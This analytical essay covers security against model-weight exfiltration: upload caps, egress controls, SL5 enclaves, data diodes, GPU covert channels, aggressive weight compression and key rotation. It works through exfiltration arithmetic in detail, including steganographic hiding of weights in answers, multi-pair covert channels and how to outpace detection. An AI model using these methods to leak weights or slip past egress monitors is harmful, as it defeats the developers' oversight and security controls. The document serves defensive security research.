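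In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed capping the total data that inference servers, the machines that run a finished model for its users, may send out. He thought this cap would be relatively simple to enforce. He sketched a building with one entrance, thick walls and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Splitters on the outgoing fibre copy the traffic to several independent monitors, ideally built from different hardware so that one hidden backdoor can't disable them all. The cable is also slow, so the weights would take a long time to leave even if every monitor failed.

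The scheme works only if legitimate output is small compared with the weights. Greenblatt estimated the ratio from how developers spend money. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which divide a training budget between model size and training data, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. If a company's best model handled vastly more tokens for users than it saw in training, the company would have done better to train a larger model. Greenblatt therefore guessed that the best model's lifetime use would be at most 100 times its training text.

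That guess leaves a wide range. A hundred times the training text is 2,000 tokens for each parameter, which takes up only 8 or 16 bits. The range narrows because most of those tokens are probably prompts, which the data centre never has to send out. Greenblatt called the ratio the main uncertainty in his proposal and said only the developers have the data to settle it. He also warned that the argument fails for cheaper models, which developers train to be small and run for enormous numbers of users.

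### Shrinking the legitimate output

A developer can lower the ratio by compressing what it sends. Greenblatt's method uses a second, weaker model that the developer can accept losing. One copy runs alongside the strong model in an inner data centre, and another runs in an outer data centre that serves users.

1. The outer centre receives a user's question, gives it a number, and passes it inside with a random seed.
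2. The strong model writes its answer, using the seed for any random choices.
3. The inner centre encodes the answer according to how well the weak model predicts each token, and sends out only the code and the question's number.
4. The outer centre uses its own copy of the weak model to turn the code back into text for the user.

The encoding, called arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the weak model gave probability p, so a token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. The strong model's output takes fewer bits to send as the weak model learns to imitate it. The developer can also train the strong model to avoid needless departures from the weak model's predictions.

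Users want to see an answer as it is generated, but the overhead of sending each token in a separate message would outweigh the savings from compression. Greenblatt suggested grouping 128 conversations and sending ten tokens of each at a time. At a tenth of a bit per token, the text in each message takes about 128 bits, so an 8- or 16-bit label for the whole group adds little.

The figure of a tenth of a bit per token was a hope. In an experiment for the proposal, Fabien Roger trained a large model on question-and-answer examples, trained a small model on the large model's answers, and measured how well the small model predicted new answers. With these predictions, the answers could be compressed to less than one bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt thought it unlikely to get below 0.1 bits without further measures. The large model always picked its most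 likely token, which probably makes its text easier to predict than randomly sampled text.

The difference matters a great deal in his own example, which supposes that a future GPT-6 has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books come to ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, which is closer to what Roger measured, they come to 100 terabytes, the same size as the weights.

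A system that writes several answers and keeps the best can discard the others inside the data centre, and a model's intermediate reasoning can stay there too. Researchers who use the model heavily can work in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit. The separate limit matters because a company's staff may move more data than its customers do. One commenter on the proposal gave the example of an employee who runs a large automated test and then downloads all the output to analyse it.

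### Setting the cap

To set a cap, the operator estimates the legitimate output per day after compression, adds some room for busy periods, and checks how long the weights would take to leave at that rate. Suppose a model has two terabytes of weights and sends users ten billion tokens a day, a little less than Greenblatt's rough estimate for GPT-4 in 2024. The table shows how long a thief would need to steal the weights if the cap equals the legitimate output and the thief uses the whole cap. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size.

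| Form of the output | Output per day | Time to send 2 TB | Time at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, about 32 bits per token | 40 GB | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 1 bit per token | 1.25 GB | 4.4 years | 13 months |
| 0.1 bits per token | 0.125 GB | 44 years | 11 years |

Without compression, the cap keeps the weights from fully leaking for a few weeks. At one bit per token, it does so for long enough that the model becomes outdated, which resembles Gligor's rule that an encryption key should expire before it has fully leaked. But these times shrink proportionally as the model becomes more popular. With ten times as many tokens, the 4.4 years become about five months. Images and video make the cap much less effective, since a one-megabyte picture takes as much room as about 250,000 tokens of plain text and Greenblatt's weak model doesn't help compress it.

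Allowing for busy periods also gives the thief spare capacity. If the busiest hour needs three times the average rate and the operator sets a constant cap to match, two-thirds of the capacity goes unused over a day. In the one-bit case, that is 2.5 gigabytes a day, enough to carry two terabytes in a little over two years without displacing any answers. The operator can deny the thief most of this capacity by also capping the daily total, or by holding non-urgent output until quiet hours.

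If a cap is too loose, a patient thief can still steal the weights in small amounts. Another commenter imagined a 0.64-terabyte model that leaks 128 bytes in each conversation. The full weights would take about 42 years to leak at ten million conversations a month, but five months at a billion.

### Smaller weights and hidden messages

Thieves can change both sides of the ratio. They can compress the weights before sending them, which Greenblatt expected to shrink them by some constant factor. Developers often store weights at reduced precision, and going from 16 bits to 4 bits per parameter cuts the size to a quarter. A thief can probably compress them further, because the developer needs weights that run fast for users, while the thief has to unpack them only once, can do it slowly, and can repair some of the damage from compression with further training.

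The thief could also use the stolen machines to train a smaller copy of the model and send that out. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do unnoticed because it would occupy many GPUs for a long time. He also saw little advantage over training a model elsewhere, unless GPUs were extremely scarce.

The developer can make a slow theft harder by regularly reordering the neurons within a layer, which doesn't change what the model computes as long as their connections move with them. Pieces of the weights stolen on different days then no longer fit together, so the thief has to undo the shuffle inside the data centre before sending each piece, or send more data.

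Sending the pieces is also difficult. A thief could create fake users and put the weights in the answers sent to them, but would have to keep up a large volume of fake traffic for a long time. The thief could instead hide the weights in answers to real users by nudging the model's choice of words, but Greenblatt doubted that anyone could hide many bits this way without users noticing worse answers.

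A commenter suggested blocking any outgoing text to which a small, secret language model assigned a low probability. Greenblatt preferred compression, which handles the same problem without a threshold. Improbable text takes more bits to encode, so a thief who sends it uses up the allowance faster.

A stronger test checks whether the answer is the one the model would have given. Greenblatt's scheme already has the outer centre choose the random seed. The prompt, the seed and the weights almost completely determine the correct answer, so a separate machine can repeat the calculation and compare. Even if it checks only one answer in 100, picked at random, a thief who alters 500 answers escapes detection less than 1% of the time. With 500 hidden bits in each, those answers would carry about 31 kilobytes.

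The comparison has to allow some mismatches because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences sometimes decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. If one token in 100 could legitimately be either of two, the thief can still hide about 0.01 bits per token, or 12.5 megabytes a day in the example above. Stealing two terabytes at that rate would take more than 400 years. The checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, and the check is useless if the thief controls that machine too.

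Greenblatt said he was not a security expert. He estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would force thieves to physically break into the building, at relatively low cost to the developer, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. The 25% estimate seems about right for a popular commercial model, because so much depends on getting well below one bit per token.

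### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls among more than 100 new security measures. Most of the other measures, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, follow established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the egress controls more unusual and called them experimental.

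Anthropic wanted its limits to slow a theft enough that it could notice the unusual traffic and block it, whereas Greenblatt wanted a total so low that the weights could never leave over the network. The company expected to tighten the limits until even a thief who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. It also reported an immediate benefit, because engineers had to work out where data was leaving its systems before they could limit it. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move weights to airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside ones, if the limits proved too weak.

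Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts egress controls first in a list of ten notable measures and says they make theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The description gives neither the size of the limit nor the share of systems it covers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that the company redacts passages partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Publishing the size of a properly enforced cap should not weaken it, but listing the uncovered systems would show attackers which ones to target.

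The February report is clearer about which attackers the protections are not meant to stop:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an employee;
- about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state;
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

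A cap that relies on detection protects least against these attackers, because an insider may know what the monitors look for and a state can wait for months. In an April 2026 risk update for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic repeated its description of the controls and the exclusions. It added that the model itself occasionally received relatively sensitive access inside the company, which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

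Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, again lists egress limits as one of ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new attack methods remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop them. The company also gave reasons to expect protecting weights to get harder: it is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, attackers' tools are improving faster than defences, and stealing weights becomes more attractive as the company blocks other ways of copying its models.

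Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions for weights whose theft would be extremely bad. The objection is fair, because a tight cap on outbound data is easiest to apply to an unreleased model, which has no customer traffic to accommodate.

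### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars and a state's infrastructure. The draft builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, which includes covert channel analysis.

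The draft describes two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network and may span several sites. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, such as training and inference systems. An enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Research experiments by AI models run outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the SL5 Network.

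Hardware at the boundary of each enclave limits the rate of outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues also call for traffic monitoring and searches for hidden messages, but they treat the hardware limit as the measure that still works when an attack goes undetected. Like the Common Criteria and unlike the Orange Book, the standard gives no numerical limit. Each organisation has to choose one that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

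To stay within the limit, a developer can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave or remove a model's reasoning before its answer leaves. The developer can also let the strong model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. A plan takes up a few kilobytes, while the experiment's code and logs may take gigabytes.

The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and Thiergart and colleagues write that a developer needs other controls if this is false. They mostly avoid the problem of customer traffic because their main example has no customers. It is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for internal work than for sale. The cap looks practical there. A company that earns its income by serving the same model to millions of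 people would have to run that service elsewhere and protect the weights there separately.

Training across several sites is harder because the sites have to exchange updates to the model, and a full update contains about as many numbers as the model has parameters. For the two-terabyte model above, one uncompressed exchange a day would send about 1,600 times as much data as a cap of 1.25 gigabytes allows, and most training methods exchange updates far more often than that. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires that anything above the limit travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make distributed training infeasible. They suggest one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day, and list the question as open.

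### One-way links in RAND's inference design

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built data centres at Security Level 5 that only run finished models. They divide their systems into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes. A data diode is a link that physically can't carry data backwards, for example a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. RAND also wants engineers to prove mathematically that the protocols between the parts behave as specified.

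A diode prevents the covert signalling through acknowledgements that led Kang and Moskowitz to design the Pump. Questions enter the protected part through a one-way link, so nothing inside can signal by delaying a confirmation. Without confirmations, the sender has to repeat messages or add redundancy in case some get lost. Answers still have to leave, and an outward-pointing diode limits only the direction of the data, so the exit also needs a rate limit.

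RAND judges that developers could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and suggests using them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Unlike the SL5 draft, this design serves outside users, but probably few enough to keep the output small.

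### Paths without a cap

A cap limits only the paths where it is installed. An employee can walk out with a storage device, which is why Greenblatt wanted guards to search people as they left. A tenant who shares a GPU or a server's memory with the protected system may receive a covert signal that never crosses the capped cable. Even on the cable, the timing of messages can carry extra bits, though Greenblatt thought engineers could keep this negligible.

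A more ordinary gap is that other companies may hold copies of the weights. According to Anthropic's February report, Claude models are available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic requires equivalent security controls from outside partners, but the examples it gives in the ASL-3 report, such as audit logs and penetration tests, don't include egress limits. A tight cap at some hosts doesn't slow a thief who can reach a host without one.

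Thieves may also get what they want without taking the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, nobody accessed the weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A rival can also distil a model, which means training its own model on the other's answers. Anthropic counts an unauthorised distillation attempt as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they measurably improve the rival's model. At 10,000 tokens each, that many transcripts come to about 400 megabytes of plain text, sent as normal answers to accounts that look like normal customers.

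A cap sized for terabytes does not protect small secrets. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the research and software that would let a rival build a comparable model, and the central idea of a new training method may fit on a page. The encryption key is another small secret when couriers carry encrypted weights between enclaves on disks. A thief who gets hold of a disk needs only the key, which would pass through any cap in this section almost at once.

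## Leak rates compared with the size of the secret: weights, keys and prompts

The danger of a leak rate depends on how many bits the attacker needs. A modern encryption key has 256 bits. A 1,000-token prompt has about 16,000, at 16 bits per token, and one terabyte of weights has eight trillion. The table divides each of these sizes by five leak rates. The lowest three are the Orange Book's thresholds. The other two are raw rates measured on NVIDIA chips. *PAGE404* reports 8,500 bits per second between MIG partitions, and Han and Talbot reached 44 million between tenants on the same SMs.

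| Rate, bits per second | 256-bit key | 1,000-token prompt | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 1.9 days | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 4.3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 30 years |
| 44 million | 6 microseconds | 0.4 milliseconds | 2.1 days |

At any given leak rate, the weights take about 31 billion times as long to transfer as the key. Error correction lengthens the times in the last two rows by roughly a tenth, and setting up the channel would take longer than transferring the key. Other corrections change the times in the weights column far more.

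### Many pairs and smaller weights

Suppose 1,000 sender-receiver pairs run on separate GH200 modules and each pair leaks a different gigabyte. Their rates add up to 8.5 million bits per second, so the terabyte leaks out in 11 days instead of 30 years. The pairs need separate modules because all the partitions on one GH200 share page counters.

An attacker would struggle to share a chip with a large model. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of 13 H100s, so an operator running such a model gives it whole chips, leaving no partition for another tenant. The attacker and the model then share only the host's memory, where *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports reliable rates of 20 to 50 bits per second. At 50 bits per second, one sender-receiver pair would take 5,000 years to leak the weights, and 1,000 pairs, each with its own memory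 controller, would take five. Small models are more exposed, since a seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter fits in a partition and would leak from it in about five months.

Thieves can also compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how small the weights can get when the compressed model doesn't have to run quickly. The method splits each layer's weights into short groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a codebook. It then compresses the remaining error the same way, up to four times.

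This compression left a model of 1.5 billion parameters with 1.15 bits per parameter, about 14 times less than the usual 16. The team then retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training text. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6%. Random weights retrained the same way did no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. At 14-fold compression, one pair at 8,500 bits per second needs about two years to leak the terabyte, and 1,000 pairs need less than a day.

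Brown and colleagues estimate that weights can be compressed by 16 to 100 times, but the evidence for the upper end is weak. A seven-billion-parameter model scored only 48.5% on MMLU at 1.52 bits per parameter, though with much less retraining. The evidence for going further is largely a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little, measured by squared error, when the team compressed them to 0.1 bits each. Squared error can be misleading because, if the weights are small numbers, replacing them all with zero would also give a small error.

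### How long a theft can go unnoticed

Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, an 11-day theft succeeds 90% of the time and a two-year theft less than 0.1% of the time.

This seems to favour the attacker with 1,000 pairs only if 1,000 pairs are no easier to notice than one. Suppose the defender has a 1% chance per day of noticing each pair. Over 11 days, 1,000 pairs give the defender about 11,000 chances, as many as a single pair gives over 30 years, and the theft almost certainly fails. For an even chance of success, the daily risk per pair would have to be about one in 16,000. Compression lowers the risk because the pairs have less to send.

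Monitors can raise the daily chance of detection. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests watching NVLink traffic and the access patterns in caches and memory. If ordinary programs moved data between GPUs in fewer, larger transfers, a fast covert channel's many small transfers would stand out. Anthropic's egress limits instead increase T, the time a theft takes. Neither approach helps much with a key, which can leak in a thirtieth of a second.

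### The slowest link

Stolen weights have to leave the data center as well as the GPU, so the slowest stage of the path sets the rate. If N sender-receiver pairs each carry r bits per second and the receivers share an exit that carries E bits per second, the weights leave at the smaller of N × r and E.

At an egress limit of 1.25 gigabytes a day, or about 116,000 bits per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights takes 2.2 years. If the receiver is behind the same limit, a covert channel of 44 million bits per second inside the GPU gains the thief nothing, because the sender could use the limited connection directly. If the receiver is an outside customer with a fast internet connection, the thief can use the channel to bypass the limit and take the terabyte in about two days.

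A channel inside a GPU therefore matters for weights only if the receiver has a faster way out than the sender. Even then it may add little, since one sender-receiver pair at 8,500 bits per second adds 7% to what the egress limit already allows, and doubling that amount takes 14 pairs. An operator that limits egress should keep customers who are not subject to the limit off the chips that hold the weights, and preferably off the same servers.

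### Leaking the key instead of the weights

Developers often store and move weights in encrypted form, and thieves may find these copies easier to reach than the machines that run the model. They might steal a backup, or one of the disks that couriers would carry between the enclaves Thiergart and colleagues describe. A thief with an encrypted copy needs only the key, so the table's times for the key apply instead of those for the weights. An egress limit therefore protects weights only if the encrypted copies also stay behind it or no untrusted program can read the key.

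Thiergart and colleagues propose that each accelerator in an enclave store its keys in a secure element, a separate part of the chip that the host machine can't access. A malicious program on the host then has no key to leak. Even if it can make the accelerator decrypt the weights, it must still leak terabytes of data. This is the most useful of the remedies because, however fast the channel is, the attacker can't leak a small key instead of the weights.

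Current chips only partly provide this. According to the draft standard, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment on the CPU, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Current designs also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a leak. Even if reads are blocked, the hardware that uses the key must take the same time whatever the key is, or a timing attack like Han and Talbot's could recover it.

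### Frequent rotation

Rotation replaces a key before all of it can leak. If a 256-bit key leaks at one bit per second and is replaced every 60 seconds, at most 60 bits escape, and the thief would have to guess the other 196. Keeping at least 128 bits unknown, which is still far too many to guess, requires replacing the key within 128/C seconds, where C is the channel's capacity in bits per second. That allows 128 seconds at one bit per second and 6.4 seconds at the 20 bits per second of the host-memory channel. The key would have to change every 15 milliseconds at the rate across MIG partitions and every three microseconds on a shared SM, so rotation is practical only against slow channels.

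Key rotation also protects encrypted data only if the old keys are gone, including any copy the sender has made. A malicious program can save a key and keep transmitting it after the system has moved to a new one. This does no harm if the key was only a login credential, because the system no longer accepts it. If the key encrypted data that the thief has recorded, the leak is as damaging as before. Rotation does nothing for a disk of encrypted weights that the thief has already copied, because the key to that copy never changes.

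New keys also need fresh randomness. If the system calculates each key from the previous one, a sender can calculate future keys in advance. It could then spend an hour leaking a key that won't be used until the hour is over.

### Keys too big to leak

Cryptographers have also tried making the key itself enormous. In these schemes the key may fill a terabyte of storage. To encrypt a message, the system:

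1. picks a random number and uses it to choose a few hundred positions in the big key;
2. reads the bits at those positions and hashes them into an ordinary short key;
3. encrypts the message with the short key and sends the random number along with it.

If a thief has stolen a tenth of a one-terabyte key, a new short key derived from about 470 positions in the large key is as hard to guess as 256 random bits. The slowest part is reading scattered positions from storage, and Bellare and Dai (2017) reduced the number of reads by taking a block of bits at each position instead of a single bit.

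The security argument assumes that the leak happens before the system encrypts the message. A sender that is still running when the system decrypts the weights can leak the short key instead of the weights. The developer could split the weights into four-kilobyte pieces, each with its own short key. The keys for a terabyte of weights would then total 7.8 gigabytes and take 85 days to leak at 8,500 bits per second. That is much longer than the 0.03 seconds needed to leak a single key, but far less than the 30 years needed to leak the weights themselves.

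### Prompts

Operators can't replace a leaked prompt as they can a leaked key, so even a slow leak of prompts containing, for example, users' medical histories does lasting harm. At one bit per second, a sender inside an AI service can leak five 1,000-token prompts a day, and it can choose the five most valuable. It can leak more by compressing them with a language model that the receiver also has. One of Brown and colleagues' heavily compressed models still predicted web text well enough to encode it in about 4.6 bits per token, which would allow 18 prompts a day. At 8,500 bits per second, the sender could leak about 46,000 prompts a day without compressing them, enough to copy everything that users send to a small service.

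Some secrets, such as the length of a model's answer, are much shorter than a prompt, and an attacker may not need a sender to get them. In the host-memory study, a program on one GPU timed its own memory reads while a language model on another GPU answered questions. The time each answer took revealed its length, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The attack failed on about a third of runs because the program couldn't detect where one answer ended and the next began.

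The program also used this timing to guess whether the model had refused to answer. On Qwen models, which refuse briefly, its balanced accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.96 in the runs that worked, where 0.5 is chance. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered nearly every question at length. A refusal is only one bit of information, but a neighbour can infer from it that someone made a forbidden request.

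These attacks need a model that keeps part of its data in the host's memory and writes there steadily. A production setup combining the serving programs vLLM and LMCache wrote in bursts, and the researchers detected nothing.

### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen technique could therefore save a rival years of work.

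Some of these techniques fit in a few lines of code. Twenty lines of 40 characters are 6,400 bits, which would leak in under two hours at one bit per second and in less than a second at 8,500 bits per second.

But covert channels are probably not the main way such ideas leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, and the experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Employees also give ideas away in casual conversations and conference talks. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, limiting how many people and machines hold a complete idea. This also helps against covert channels, because a sender can leak only what its machine holds.

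### A defence built around a tolerated rate

A defender who worries only about bulk data can accept a fairly fast leak. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to future international agreements on AI, under which one party would monitor the cables of the other's data centre and send inspectors to check that nobody trains or runs undeclared models there. The owner may try to get data past the monitors by other routes. According to the survey, researchers have sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel using ultrasound.

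MIRI proposes tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits per second instead of blocking every route completely. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take about three and a half years. Fairly cheap defences are enough to meet that limit: metal enclosures, power filters, sensors, surprise inspections and jamming.

Jamming raises the noise in Shannon's formula. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide radio band to 1,000 bits per second, the defender must keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of hardware, less than 0.5% of the racks' price. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to test a prototype.

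The estimate of three and a half years needs the same corrections as the table. With 14-fold compression, it falls to three months. The limit also has to cover the whole site, because 100 enclosures that each leak 5,000 bits per second could together leak the uncompressed model in 13 days.

The tolerated rate also weakens one of the checks MIRI wants to make possible. MIRI considers such rates nearly useless for splitting a model's work between machines, but it also says a single modern rack can hold even the largest models. An undeclared model running inside one rack would only need to exchange text with its users. At 16 bits per token, 5,000 bits per second carries about 300 tokens per second, enough for dozens of conversations at once.

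MIRI's approach also relies on the owner losing if inspectors catch it cheating even once. The survey contrasts this with guarding a secret, where one mistake by the defender can be enough. MIRI's reasoning therefore fails for keys, prompts and algorithmic insights. At 5,000 bits per second, a key leaks in about 0.05 seconds, a 1,000-token prompt in about three seconds and the 20 lines of code in just over one second. If a cloud operator catches the thief a day later and closes the account, the thief still has the secret.

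A limit on total leakage, like the one in Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, works better for secrets this small. An operator might allow at most 128 bits to escape during the life of a key. A channel at MIRI's tolerated rate would leak that much in 26 milliseconds.
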